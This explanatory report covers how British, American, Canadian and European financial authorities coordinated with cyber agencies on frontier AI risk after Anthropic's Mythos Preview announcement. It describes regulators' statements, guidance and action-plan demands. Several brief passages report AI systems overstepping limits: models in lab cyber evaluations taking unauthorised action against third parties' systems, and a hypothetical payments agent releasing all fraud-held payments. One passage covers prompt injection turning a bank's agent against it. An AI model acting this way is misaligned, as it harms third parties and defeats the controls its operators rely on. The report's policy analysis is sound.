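# How financial and other regulators work with security and economic agencies on frontier AI risk

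## Who supervises what, and why frontier AI brings the agencies together

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Since then, central banks, financial supervisors, finance ministries and cyber security agencies in several countries have worked together on the matter. They fear that attackers with such models could stop banks and other critical services from running, perhaps many at once. So far they have relied mostly on private briefings, joint statements, letters with deadlines, industry roundtables and questions from bank examiners, and have written few new rules.

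### One bank and the authorities around it

A large British bank that holds deposits and moves payments has a prudential supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England and monitors the bank's soundness. Its conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), monitors how it treats customers and behaves in markets. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, is responsible for the economy as a whole and prepares the laws under which both regulators work, but it does not supervise banks day to day. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, deals with cyber threats. In a joint statement of May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury call the NCSC the UK's technical cyber authority. The NCSC can advise banks but has no power to give them orders.

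Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in a program that thousands of organisations use. The NCSC may be the first to know how attackers exploit it and whether they are already using it against power companies or hospitals. But it will not usually know whether our bank runs the program in its payment system or only in something minor. The PRA has a better idea, because its supervisors have seen the bank's account of its important services, how long customers could do without them and which systems they depend on. They have seen the same from its competitors, so they can notice when several banks rely on one supplier.

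The FCA hears from far more firms than the PRA does and learns early how customers are being harmed. In October 2026 it received the second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years, according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* (2026). The Treasury has the least technical information of the four, but it can judge when a bank's outage becomes a problem for the government, because wages go unpaid or because ministers may need to commit public money. None of the four is well placed to know what next year's models will be able to do. The developers know most about that, and no financial authority supervises them.

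The United States divides the work differently, among several federal prudential supervisors, including the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury that supervises national banks. These supervisors depend on outside knowledge in much the same way. At a House committee hearing in December 2026, covered in FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, the head of the OCC said that his agency draws on the Treasury's cyber security resources. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said at the hearing that her staff spend a lot of time with partners around the government to keep up with the latest threats.

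### Attackers with models, and agents without permission

Two different dangers go under the name of frontier AI risk in finance, and the authorities do not always keep them apart.

In one, the bank is the victim. An attacker uses a model to find a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and write an exploit (a way to break in through it), then gets inside before the bank has installed the patch that removes the flaw. In their joint statement, the British authorities say such attacks endanger firms' safety and soundness, customers, market integrity and financial stability. These match the signatories' mandates almost one for one, which partly explains why they signed the statement together.

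Frontier AI can leave banks less time to respond to cyberattacks. The law firm A&O Shearman writes in *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) that frontier models help attackers turn a newly published patch into a working exploit within hours, and that AI agents then try it on many organisations at once. (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on other systems with little human direction.) The firm advises companies during incidents, so it has a commercial interest in stressing this threat. It also points out that a bank may have to cut off accounts or take systems offline to contain an attack, which may interrupt the service its supervisor expects it to keep running. Hasty patching can do the same. These risks exist however fast the attack is. A security agency will tend to press for the quickest fix, whereas a prudential supervisor also has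 to ask what the fix might break. If they advise the bank separately, the bank has to resolve the conflict alone.

The other danger comes from the bank's own AI agents and requires no attacker. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), by Chris Reed of Queen Mary University of London and his co-authors, explains how it arises. The user sets an agent's goal, and the agent chooses the means, changes them as it learns more, may use other AI systems to help, and acts directly on the outside world, for example by making payments. An agent told to clear a queue of payments held for fraud checks could do so by releasing them all.

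Reed and colleagues would keep the bank mainly responsible for what its AI agents do, but would also hold its suppliers to account. They think the bank can't simply answer for an agent as it would for an employee, because regulation assumes that the responsible person can foresee and control a risk, and with agents the knowledge this requires is scattered along a supply chain. The developer knows the model's failings but not how the bank will use it. The company that adapts the model for banking may know less about the model than the developer and less about its use than the bank. The bank understands the use but may not know about the failings. Microsoft helped fund the work, though the conclusion hardly favours suppliers. The FCA's Mills Review, a study of how AI will affect retail finance, also recognises that the regulator may be unable to find somebody responsible for what an AI system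 decides.

Risk in this second sense depends on what a system is allowed to do and whether anyone can undo its actions, so a more sophisticated model is not always riskier. The OCC gives its examiners an example, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig retells in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

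The distinction affects who takes the lead. A security agency has most to contribute where there is an adversary to track. A misbehaving AI agent inside a bank is mainly a problem with the bank's own controls, so it falls to the bank's supervisors. But the two dangers can overlap. An attacker can turn a bank's agent against it by planting instructions in text the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that escapes its limits in one organisation can also break into another's systems. Something similar has already happened in testing. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that advanced models undergoing cyber security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised action against third parties' systems.

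### From statute to private briefing

The authorities have instruments of very different legal force, and few of them may use the whole range. In descending order:

| Instrument | Who can issue it | What follows if a firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, often on a proposal from the finance ministry | The penalties that the act lays down, through regulators or courts |
| Rule | A regulator to which a statute gives the power, usually after consultation | Fines, public censure, limits on the firm's business |
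| Guidance | Regulators, alone or jointly; security agencies on technical matters | No breach in itself, but it may weigh in the judgement whether the firm kept the underlying rule |
| Supervisory letter | The firm's own supervisor | Closer supervision, then a formal requirement or order |
| Examiner's question | The staff who examine the firm | A refusal to answer can be a breach; a bad answer can become a finding that the firm must put right |
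| Private briefing | Any authority, including a finance minister or a security agency | Nothing directly, though the firm can no longer say that it did not know |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs technology risk in financial firms, is at the top of this order. Britain has a recent example of a rule that was not prompted by Mythos. On 18 March 2026 the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England published the final policy for a single reporting regime, under which firms must report serious incidents through one portal and supply information about the outside companies they depend on. The law firm BCLP describes the regime in *Cyber resilience in financial services* (2026) and expects the regulators to use more of their powers soon.

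Guidance is harder to classify than the table suggests. American banking agencies wrote into their own regulations in 2021 that guidance lacks the force of law. In Britain, regulators can fine a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, and A&O Shearman expects new cyber guidance to shape what supervisors regard as reasonable. The regulators published that guidance in draft in November 2026. It contains no new rules, but the regulators assume in their own cost-benefit analysis that firms will review their arrangements and fix them where necessary, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out in *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). The regulators also propose that every firm in scope should use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a structured list of the results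 that good cyber security should achieve. The NCSC, a security agency, cannot give banks orders, but it gains some influence over them because their supervisors have taken up its framework.

A supervisor's letter to a single firm gets its force from the rule it cites. If a bank's reply is poor, the supervisor can use formal powers, for instance to require the bank to hold more capital or stop a line of business.

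An examiner's question sets no standard for a bank to meet, but the bank must answer it, because banks on both sides of the Atlantic have a binding duty to deal openly with their supervisors. The clearest recent case is the framework for examiners that the OCC issued on 4 November 2026 on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. An examiner who follows it might ask what an agent has permission to do, which of its decisions need a human's approval, and how the bank would suspend it or reverse what it has done (National Law Review, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, 2026). The OCC says the framework creates no requirements, but the law firm Jones Day notes in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) that examiners may refer to it when they assess a bank. Banks can therefore read it to see what examiners are likely to ask.

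The framework also filled a gap left in April, when the OCC (2026), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised joint guidance on model risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes their reason, which was that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC examiners had no framework for these models until more than six months later.

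A finance ministry can propose a statute or call a meeting, and a security agency can write technical guidance and give briefings. Only supervisors can require a particular bank to do something by a particular date, but they know less about the threat than the security agency does. Joint action combines the security agency's knowledge with the supervisors' powers.

### What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

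Anthropic published two documents that day. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described Claude Mythos Preview as an unreleased general-purpose model that had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, but would give defenders access so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

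That restricted programme is called Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch. Most were technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and one was a bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, and a public report within 90 days on what it had learned. It said it would work with security organisations on practical recommendations, possibly including standards for regulated industries. It also said it had been in ongoing discussions with American officials about what the model could do in attack and defence.

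The second document is a technical post by the company's researchers, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Three of its points mattered a good deal to supervisors. First, Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these abilities, which came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, any developer who makes similar general improvements may produce a model with the same abilities. Second, people without security training could use the abilities. Third, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the company had found were still unpatched. The researchers expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run but warned that "the transitional period may be tumultuous".

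All this was Anthropic's account of its own product, and the researchers acknowledged that outsiders could check little of it at the time. They could not responsibly describe unfixed flaws, so they published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them, which would let others confirm later that Anthropic had the details in April. The authorities therefore had to decide how seriously to take a warning they could not yet test.

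### Why the calls began within days

Financial authorities took Anthropic's new model seriously at once. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks on the same day, 7 April. On Friday 10 April, the Bank of Canada discussed the model with the country's main banks and its finance department. By Sunday, the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury were in talks with the NCSC and major banks, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters in *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026).

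Much of this comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The Canadian meeting is better sourced, because a central bank spokesperson confirmed it to Karadeglija (2026) of The Canadian Press, though the emailed statement mentions only "cyber-related events". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) that the American meeting undoubtedly reflected Anthropic's earlier talks with the government. This is the firm's inference, though the timing makes it plausible.

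The main reason for the haste of the announcement is that banks share software. Supervisors mostly work firm by firm, with an examiner looking at one bank's controls and asking that bank to fix any weaknesses. But a flaw in a common operating system exposes every bank that uses it on the same day, along with their suppliers and the exchanges and payment systems that connect them. Central banks are particularly concerned with this systemic risk, the risk that a disruption spreads until the financial system can no longer provide its services. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to watch for cross-border risks, later raised the same point. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern".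 Martin reports that Bailey asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once.

Defenders had a head start only until someone else had a comparable model. In its April announcement, Anthropic gave the authorities no estimate of when that would happen, saying only that it would not be long. In June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join, and said it expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

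The authorities also had to get their facts from an unusual source. Anthropic, a private company, held the list of flaws. One large bank was among the launch partners, but the announcement named no financial supervisor. An authority that wanted to know how exposed its banks were had to ask Anthropic or someone already talking to it. Bailey asked, and the company agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, according to the law firm CMS in *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

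Some countries already had forums for such discussions. The Bank of Canada's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group* is a standing partnership of authorities and firms that runs crisis simulations and coordinates the response to disruptions. In Britain, Mythos was on the agenda for the next meeting of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), according to a person with knowledge of the matter quoted in a Bloomberg story that Insurance Journal ran as *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

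The participants did not necessarily know what to do. Ten days after the announcement, Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem said at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings that no one yet knew the full implications. Canada's finance minister called the model a "test case" for how governments respond to new technologies (Lord 2026).

### Where the approaches part

Authorities that agree on the danger still disagree about method, including how formal their contact should be. Canada used a standing body with a mandate and a fixed membership, while in Washington two officials summoned the people they wanted. Despite its formal structure, the Canadian body met within three days.

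A second dispute is over how far regulators should bind firms with rules. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the FCA does not intend to write rules specific to AI, and the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has said that the response "shouldn't always be more rules". On this view, existing duties already cover the problem, and a rule about today's models would soon be out of date. The opposing view is that a bank can delay meeting a supervisor's expectation more easily than it can delay complying with a law, and that expectations do not apply to suppliers outside the supervisor's remit.

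In a closed meeting, officials can discuss specific weaknesses without revealing them to attackers or frightening depositors. A public statement has to be vaguer, but it reaches every firm, and outsiders can hold the issuing agencies to it.

CMORG's members, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos*, are the authorities, the banks' trade body UK Finance, eight of the largest banks, four providers of financial infrastructure and two insurers. Small building societies have no seat of their own, though they may run the same operating systems as the members.

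## The British case for restating existing rules jointly

On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and HM Treasury published a short statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. It was meant for every regulated financial firm in Britain, including the small building societies that have no seat on the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). The three authorities told firms to act but made no new rules.

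### Why one message, and why no rules

The statement came 38 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Rules usually take far longer. The regulators first consulted on their new incident-reporting regime in December 2024 and settled the policy in March 2026, according to the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026). Firms need not comply until 18 March 2027, according to Sidley's *UK Operational Incident and Third-Party Reporting Rules*. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the incident-reporting rules were not urgent and Parliament lets the regulators skip consultation when delay would harm consumers or endanger firms' soundness. But even an emergency rule has to state what firms must do, and in April the authorities could not yet check what Anthropic had told them about its model.

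A joint message also spares banks the conflict between a security agency that wants quick fixes and a supervisor that worries about what they might break. The authorities address both concerns in one sentence of the statement, saying that firms should fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and at scale, "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so". This doesn't tell a bank what to do when it has to choose, but it makes it harder for either body to fault the bank later merely for weighing one risk against the other.

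The main reason for adding no rules is that the existing ones focus on outcomes. Since 2022 British firms have had to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the service could suffer before causing intolerable harm. They must be able to stay within that tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The rules don't list attacks, so regulators need not amend them whenever attackers get better tools.

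Bailey (2026) relied on this in a letter of 9 July to Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee. He wrote that the British approach already assumes disruption will happen, and that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as severe but plausible. A recovery plan that satisfied the rule in March could therefore fall short of the same rule in July. This is convenient for regulators facing a fast-moving threat, but it also means that a firm's obligations can grow without consultation.

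### The five domains of the statement

The authorities set out what firms should be doing under five headings.

**Governance and strategy.** Boards and senior managers should understand frontier AI risks well enough to set the firm's direction and oversee the people who manage those risks. Spending should reflect the threat, including the extra exposure from systems their makers no longer support. Firms should also consider whether they have appropriate insurance. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which oversees the stability of the financial system, repeated most of this list in July but left out insurance.

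**Vulnerabilities.** Firms should be able to sort, rank and fix large numbers of flaws quickly, with automation where appropriate. This is hard, the FPC explains in the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), because staff have to rule out false alarms, judge how serious each flaw is, find the systems and services it affects, and give it to the right team. That team then has to write the fix, test it and install it safely on live systems. A bank that uses AI only to find flaws faster will mostly lengthen the queue for the later steps.

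**Third parties.** Firms should know which outside applications, software libraries and services they have built into their networks, including open-source software, and be ready to fix flaws that others find in them. A bank has the least control here, because even if it knows that its payment system contains a certain open-source library, it can't make the volunteers who maintain the library produce a patch. The FPC accepts that the pace of repair depends partly on software vendors, open-source maintainers and AI developers, but the statement isn't directed at any of them.

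**Protection.** The authorities want firms to control access, secure their networks and protect their data, so that an attacker using AI has less to target. Most of this is ordinary good practice, and the authorities warn that firms that have neglected the basics will become increasingly exposed. The newer suggestion is that firms consider automated and AI-enabled defences, which could respond at close to the speed of an attack.

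**Response and recovery.** In the shortest of the five sections, the authorities say firms should recover quickly and read the "effective practices" on cyber response and recovery that the regulators published in October 2025. When measuring disruption, the most mature firms had considered the value and volume of the business affected as well as how long the disruption lasted, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). Value and volume matter because two hours without payments does more damage on a payday than on a quiet Sunday. The examples come mainly from large, complex firms, although the regulators thought the principles would often suit others. They also predate Mythos by almost six months, so in this section the authorities were restating existing guidance.

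### "Need to take action" and the footnote

The authorities write that firms "need to take action" on the cyber risks of frontier AI. In a footnote, they add that the note is "not intended to introduce new expectations" and only brings together existing messages.

Both can be true if the need comes from an older duty, and the authorities indicate this by opening the first sentence with a reference to their operational resilience rules and expectations. A bank that must keep payments running through a severe but plausible attack has to prepare once such an attack becomes more plausible. The wording of the five domains is also softer. Most items use "should", and firms need only "consider" insurance and AI-enabled defences.

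The footnote is harder to defend on the particulars. A compliance officer who read the operational resilience rules in 2025 would hardly have concluded that the board had to understand frontier AI, or that the bank should consider defences run by AI. Lawyers noticed this at once. Baker McKenzie (2026) found no new requirements in the statement, but saw "a clear supervisory signal" about how the FCA expects firms to interpret existing rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, said the statement was more about recalibrating firms' existing approaches than introducing requirements.

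The footnote is right that firms have no new duty, but it understates how much the authorities have added to the existing one. Since 15 May, it has been much harder for a bank to argue convincingly that it did not know what its supervisors thought the rules required against AI-driven attacks.

### CMORG's guidance and the NCSC's part in it

The authorities kept the statement general and left most of the practical detail to CMORG, which the Bank and the trade body UK Finance co-chair. CMORG had already set up an AI Taskforce in 2024, when firms were rapidly adopting generative AI, according to a 2026 Bank of England letter. The taskforce's first product, released in May 2025, was a review of existing guidance on generative AI, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG AI Taskforce releases comprehensive AI Baseline Guidance* (2025).

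In May 2026 CMORG called a meeting of firms, authorities, the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. It held a webinar on frontier AI for regulated firms on 14 May, the day before the joint statement, and issued its *Firm Guidance for Frontier AI* in early June. Firms with no seat on the group had access to the webinar and the guidance, but not to the meeting.

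Unlike the joint statement, the guidance indicates how quickly firms need to fix flaws. They may have to cut the time from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). Each firm should set its own targets according to risk, as CMORG does not impose these times as deadlines.

It also covers the conflict between patching quickly and keeping services running in more detail. FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) includes among its controls several decisions for a firm to make before an attack. A named executive should own the risk. The firm's risk appetite, its formal account of how much risk it will accept, should explicitly support rapid fixes and address the disruption to services they may cause. Staff should agree emergency routes for urgent patches in advance, so that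 an engineer who finds a critical flaw overnight knows who can authorise an outage. They should also have other protections ready for when they cannot patch at once, such as cutting a vulnerable server off from the internet.

CMORG also wants firms to replace periodic security assessments with continuous ones, explore ways to automate the first steps of containing an incident, and remove or isolate outdated technology. It wants them to plan together for large-scale patching across connected systems, because a patch at one bank can interrupt service at another.

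Some of the guidance covers risks from a firm's own AI, which the joint statement barely addresses. Under the guidance, firms should govern AI on the assumption that it has privileged access, like a system administrator's, and give it only the access its task needs. They should also design AI agents to fail safely and watch for unexpected behaviour. These precautions matter more because the authorities are encouraging firms to consider automated defences, and a defensive agent that can shut down servers could itself cause an outage.

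Bailey told Hillier that the NCSC had helped develop this guidance. The NCSC also gives the financial authorities threat intelligence and technical expertise, and helps them coordinate with the rest of the country. In June the NCSC and its counterparts in the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the cyber capabilities of frontier AI were developing over months, not years. The FPC cites that warning to support its view that restricted access to the best models will only give defenders more time.

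Banks also use the NCSC's work directly. In the joint statement, the authorities refer firms to the NCSC's practical guidance on frontier AI, and the FPC recommends the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit, designed for sole traders and small organisations. Small financial firms may need this help most. They often have simpler systems than a large bank, but also fewer specialists and less money to install other companies' fixes quickly.

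CMORG's guidance has no legal force, and the group calls it a baseline that it expects to revise. But the Bank of England co-chairs CMORG and so helped to write the guidance. A large bank that ignored it would probably have to explain why to the Bank's supervisors.

### From a statement in May to draft guidance in November

By July the Bank was asking whether the existing standard was high enough. In the *Financial Stability Report* of 7 July, the FPC strongly endorsed the joint statement and considered three ways the threat might develop.

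In the committee's best case, defenders use frontier AI well enough to stay ahead of attackers, but must patch constantly and depend more on a few AI companies. In the middle case, large firms adapt, but a smaller shared supplier or a telecoms network fails and disrupts several institutions at once. In the worst case, known but unfixed flaws accumulate across the sector until attackers exploit the same ones at many firms, or firms have to install patches before testing them. The committee gave no probabilities, but said that in all three cases firms will have to patch much faster and more often, which will cause more errors and a greater risk of disruption.

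The committee then asked whether firms' present ability to recover was adequate, or whether authorities should expect more of the systems behind services critical to Britain's financial stability. Its two examples were "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls a system from scratch in an isolated environment that the attacker has not reached, and a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service in the meantime. The Bank was going beyond restating rules to consider a higher standard, and it said so publicly before it asked anything of firms.

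On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine bare metal recovery plans (published in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The story describes systems entirely independent of a bank's main technology that can take over when the main systems are compromised, which sounds closer to the FPC's stand-in facility than to a rebuild. Such systems are expensive to build and maintain. The sources also said the authorities intended to work with the industry rather than introduce new requirements. The Bank declined to comment, but the account fits what the FPC had published in July.

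On 19 November, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published draft guidance on cyber risk and resilience, opening the consultation that the Bank had promised in July. The consultation runs until 26 February 2027, so firms do not yet have a final text. The guidance would apply to banks, insurers, market infrastructure such as clearing houses, and other firms under the FCA's operational resilience rules, but not to the British branches of overseas firms, according to A&O Shearman. A foreign bank's London branch would not be covered even if it ran the same software as its British competitors.

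Under the draft, firms should also be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without relying on backups that an attacker may have compromised, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*. In July, rebuilding from scratch was an example in a question about the most critical systems. If that summary is accurate, a very similar ability had become a draft expectation for every firm in scope by November.

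Katharine Braddick, the PRA's chief executive, said just before the consultation that the PRA would give operational and cyber resilience materially greater weight in its supervision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Bank plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of how firms and the sector cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also updating CBEST, a programme in which testers imitate real attacks on a firm's systems. In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

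The authorities have issued a joint statement, but they have not yet shown that they can work together as well in a crisis. When Hillier asked which part of the system led on financial services, Bailey replied that cyber resilience was "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, government and national security authorities. He added in a footnote that the Treasury is the lead government department for the sector's resilience. Sharing the lead works well enough for a document that everyone has weeks to agree on, but if several banks went down together, somebody would have to decide within hours which services to restore first. The authorities planned an exercise for December to examine how they would coordinate their response to simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI.

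### The complaint about consultation

Critics can object that the joint statement is in effect new policy. British regulators must normally consult before they make rules, and must publish an estimate of the costs and benefits. Consultation can change the result. The PRA says its final policy on incident reporting, which took account of firms' responses, significantly reduces the burden on them. Firms had no opportunity to comment before the joint statement.

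The regulators' own cost-benefit analysis of the November guidance supports the objection, since they expect the guidance to create work for firms even though it adds no new rules. The joint statement presumably had a similar effect in May, and the authorities published no estimate of its cost.

The FCA included a similar disclaimer in its review of how firms were dealing with frontier AI and cyber security, which it published largely for small and medium-sized firms. It said the review introduced no "new rules, guidance or regulatory expectations". The law firm Linklaters nevertheless reads such publications as a preview of what supervisors will ask. Nikesh Shah, compliance manager at another law firm, TLT, warns that firms which do not engage now may be caught out "when supervisory expectations harden". A small firm could reasonably treat the review as a list of expectations despite the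 disclaimer.

Restating the rules has also not removed all doubt about what they mean. According to Freshfields, firms struggle to apply existing requirements on governance and operational resilience to particular uses of AI, and remain unsure what regulators expect of boards and senior managers.

The authorities answer that the duties are old and only the threat has changed, and that firms wanted help understanding what this means for them. "Firms have asked us for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like," Nikhil Rathi of the FCA said when the consultation opened. The regulators can also point out that they are now consulting and have costed the proposals.

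But the consultation does not cover the material that deals most directly with frontier AI. On the same day, the regulators published a separate set of effective practices on the cyber risks of AI. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes these practices as non-binding, and LBC reports that they are not open for formal consultation. Firms can therefore comment formally on the general guidance about access controls, suppliers and recovery, but not on what the regulators consider good practice against AI-driven attacks.

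The authorities' answer is convincing on faster patching. Existing rules already require a bank to be able to keep its services running, and a bank that takes three weeks to fix a flaw may well fail to do so if attackers can exploit the flaw within hours. The answer is weaker on independent recovery systems. A bank might be able to stay within its impact tolerances by other, cheaper means, and rules about outcomes are supposed to leave that choice to the bank. A supervisor who insisted on one expensive method would be making policy. So far, supervisors have reportedly only encouraged the largest banks to look into independent recovery systems. They will have been doing so for at least four months when the consultation closes in February.

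## The European case for asking banks for dated action plans

In May, the British authorities told every financial firm to act on frontier AI but did not ask firms to report back. On 7 July 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly and asked each for a written action plan by 31 October. The ECB relied on DORA, the EU's act on technology risk in finance, which already applied to all these banks, and made no new rule.

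These banks are the euro area's largest, which EU law calls significant institutions. In November there were 108, according to newmoney's *Τα 6 μέτωπα που ανοίγει ο SSM*. The letter also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). National authorities, such as Germany's BaFin, supervise the smaller banks.

### What a supervisor can do with a plan

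A dated action plan is harder for a bank to ignore than a general statement, because supervisors can check whether the bank met each date. A bank can agree with a general statement and change nothing, and its supervisors may not find out until the next examination. If the bank has written that it will replace an unsupported payments server by March, they can ask in April whether it did. If the plan names the responsible executive and the budget, they also know whom to ask and how much the bank meant to spend.

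The ECB can also compare the plans, which helps it judge whether a bank's deadlines are reasonable. If one bank allows six weeks to fix a serious flaw and most banks of its size promise to do it in two, the supervisor can ask why. It may also find that thirty banks rely on the same software company to help them recover from an attack, which none of them could learn from its own plan. Finding such shared dependence is the best argument for the European method, because the authorities most fear an attack that hits many banks at once.

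The method is also fast. The ECB sent its letter 91 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, whereas firms had to comply with DORA from January 2025, more than four years after the Commission proposed it in September 2020.

A plan still doesn't guarantee that a bank will do the work, and a bank that expects its supervisors to hold it to its dates has a reason to choose dates it can easily meet. Comparing banks' plans helps here too, because an unusually slow timetable stands out, but not if all the banks are equally cautious.

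### From "elevated" to "severe"

The ECB's letter came with a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its members include the ECB, the national central banks, European and national supervisors and the European Commission. The ESRB rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The board adopted the warning, ESRB/2026/3, on 25 June and published it on 7 July.

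The main finding in the ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) is that defenders have less time to fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Researchers who discover a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they tell the public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to write a working exploit, and the ESRB says frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. Most financial firms install patches at regular intervals or after someone discloses a flaw.

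The ESRB also expects the models to find many more flaws. If too many critical patches arrive at once, a firm has to either leave some systems exposed or cut back on testing and risk an outage. The ESRB fears that many institutions could face this at the same time. It writes that the resulting rise in systemic risk could be permanent, and that there is currently no fully effective framework for containing it.

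It names four weak points. Three are the time available for patching, defenders' skills and tools, and the sector's dependence on a few AI developers, cloud companies and widely used pieces of software. Unusually for an official document, the fourth is the authorities themselves, who have to keep their expectations and stress tests up to date with the models.

The ESRB also describes three inequalities. Attackers gain from the models sooner than defenders do, because defenders have to keep services running and comply with regulation. Well-resourced institutions can adapt more easily than poor ones. Europe depends on developers based elsewhere, which affects who gets access to the best models. The ESRB expects the models to strengthen defence, but only gradually over the next few years.

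A bank should not count the warning and the letter as two independent opinions. The president of the ECB chairs the ESRB, and each document cites the other. The ESRB's warning, dated 25 June, mentions the 31 October deadline that the ECB did not announce until 7 July. The two bodies evidently prepared their documents together. This makes their message consistent, but the warning lends the letter less support than their separate dates suggest.

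### What each document can compel

The 2010 EU regulation that created the ESRB allows it to issue warnings and recommendations. A warning identifies a significant risk to the financial system, and recipients need not reply. A recommendation proposes a remedy and sets a timetable, and recipients must either act or explain why they have not. The ESRB cannot impose fines under either. Its warning on frontier AI is general, so no supervisor has to account to the ESRB for its response. The ESRB has promised to reassess the matter every quarter and consider other actions, which could include a recommendation.

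The ECB's letter has more force, though less than some of the coverage suggests. Pape's article in American Banker describes it as an order, and the law firm A&O Shearman titled its note *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, uses milder language in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). She writes that the ECB "is calling on" banks to assess the threat and develop a plan, which "should be submitted" by the deadline.

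Her legal basis is DORA. Linklaters explains that it requires banks to have a board-approved framework for managing technology risk, which they use to detect threats and respond to incidents. DORA does not mention frontier AI or a plan for dealing with it, but the ECB argues that a bank cannot meet its general duties without working out how the new threat affects it.

The ECB does have stronger powers under the 2013 regulation that made it a bank supervisor. It can require a bank to supply information. If a bank is breaching its duties or is likely to do so soon, the ECB can also require a plan to restore compliance and set a deadline for carrying it out. Buch invokes neither power. A bank that sent nothing would probably not have broken a legal deadline, but the ECB would then have a good reason to set one.

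On 31 July the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), one each for banking, securities markets, and insurance and pensions, issued a joint statement. Their main task is to get national supervisors to apply EU law in the same way, and they supervise few firms themselves. The ESAs "encourage" firms to adjust their controls in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), and say the examples in its annex add no requirements.

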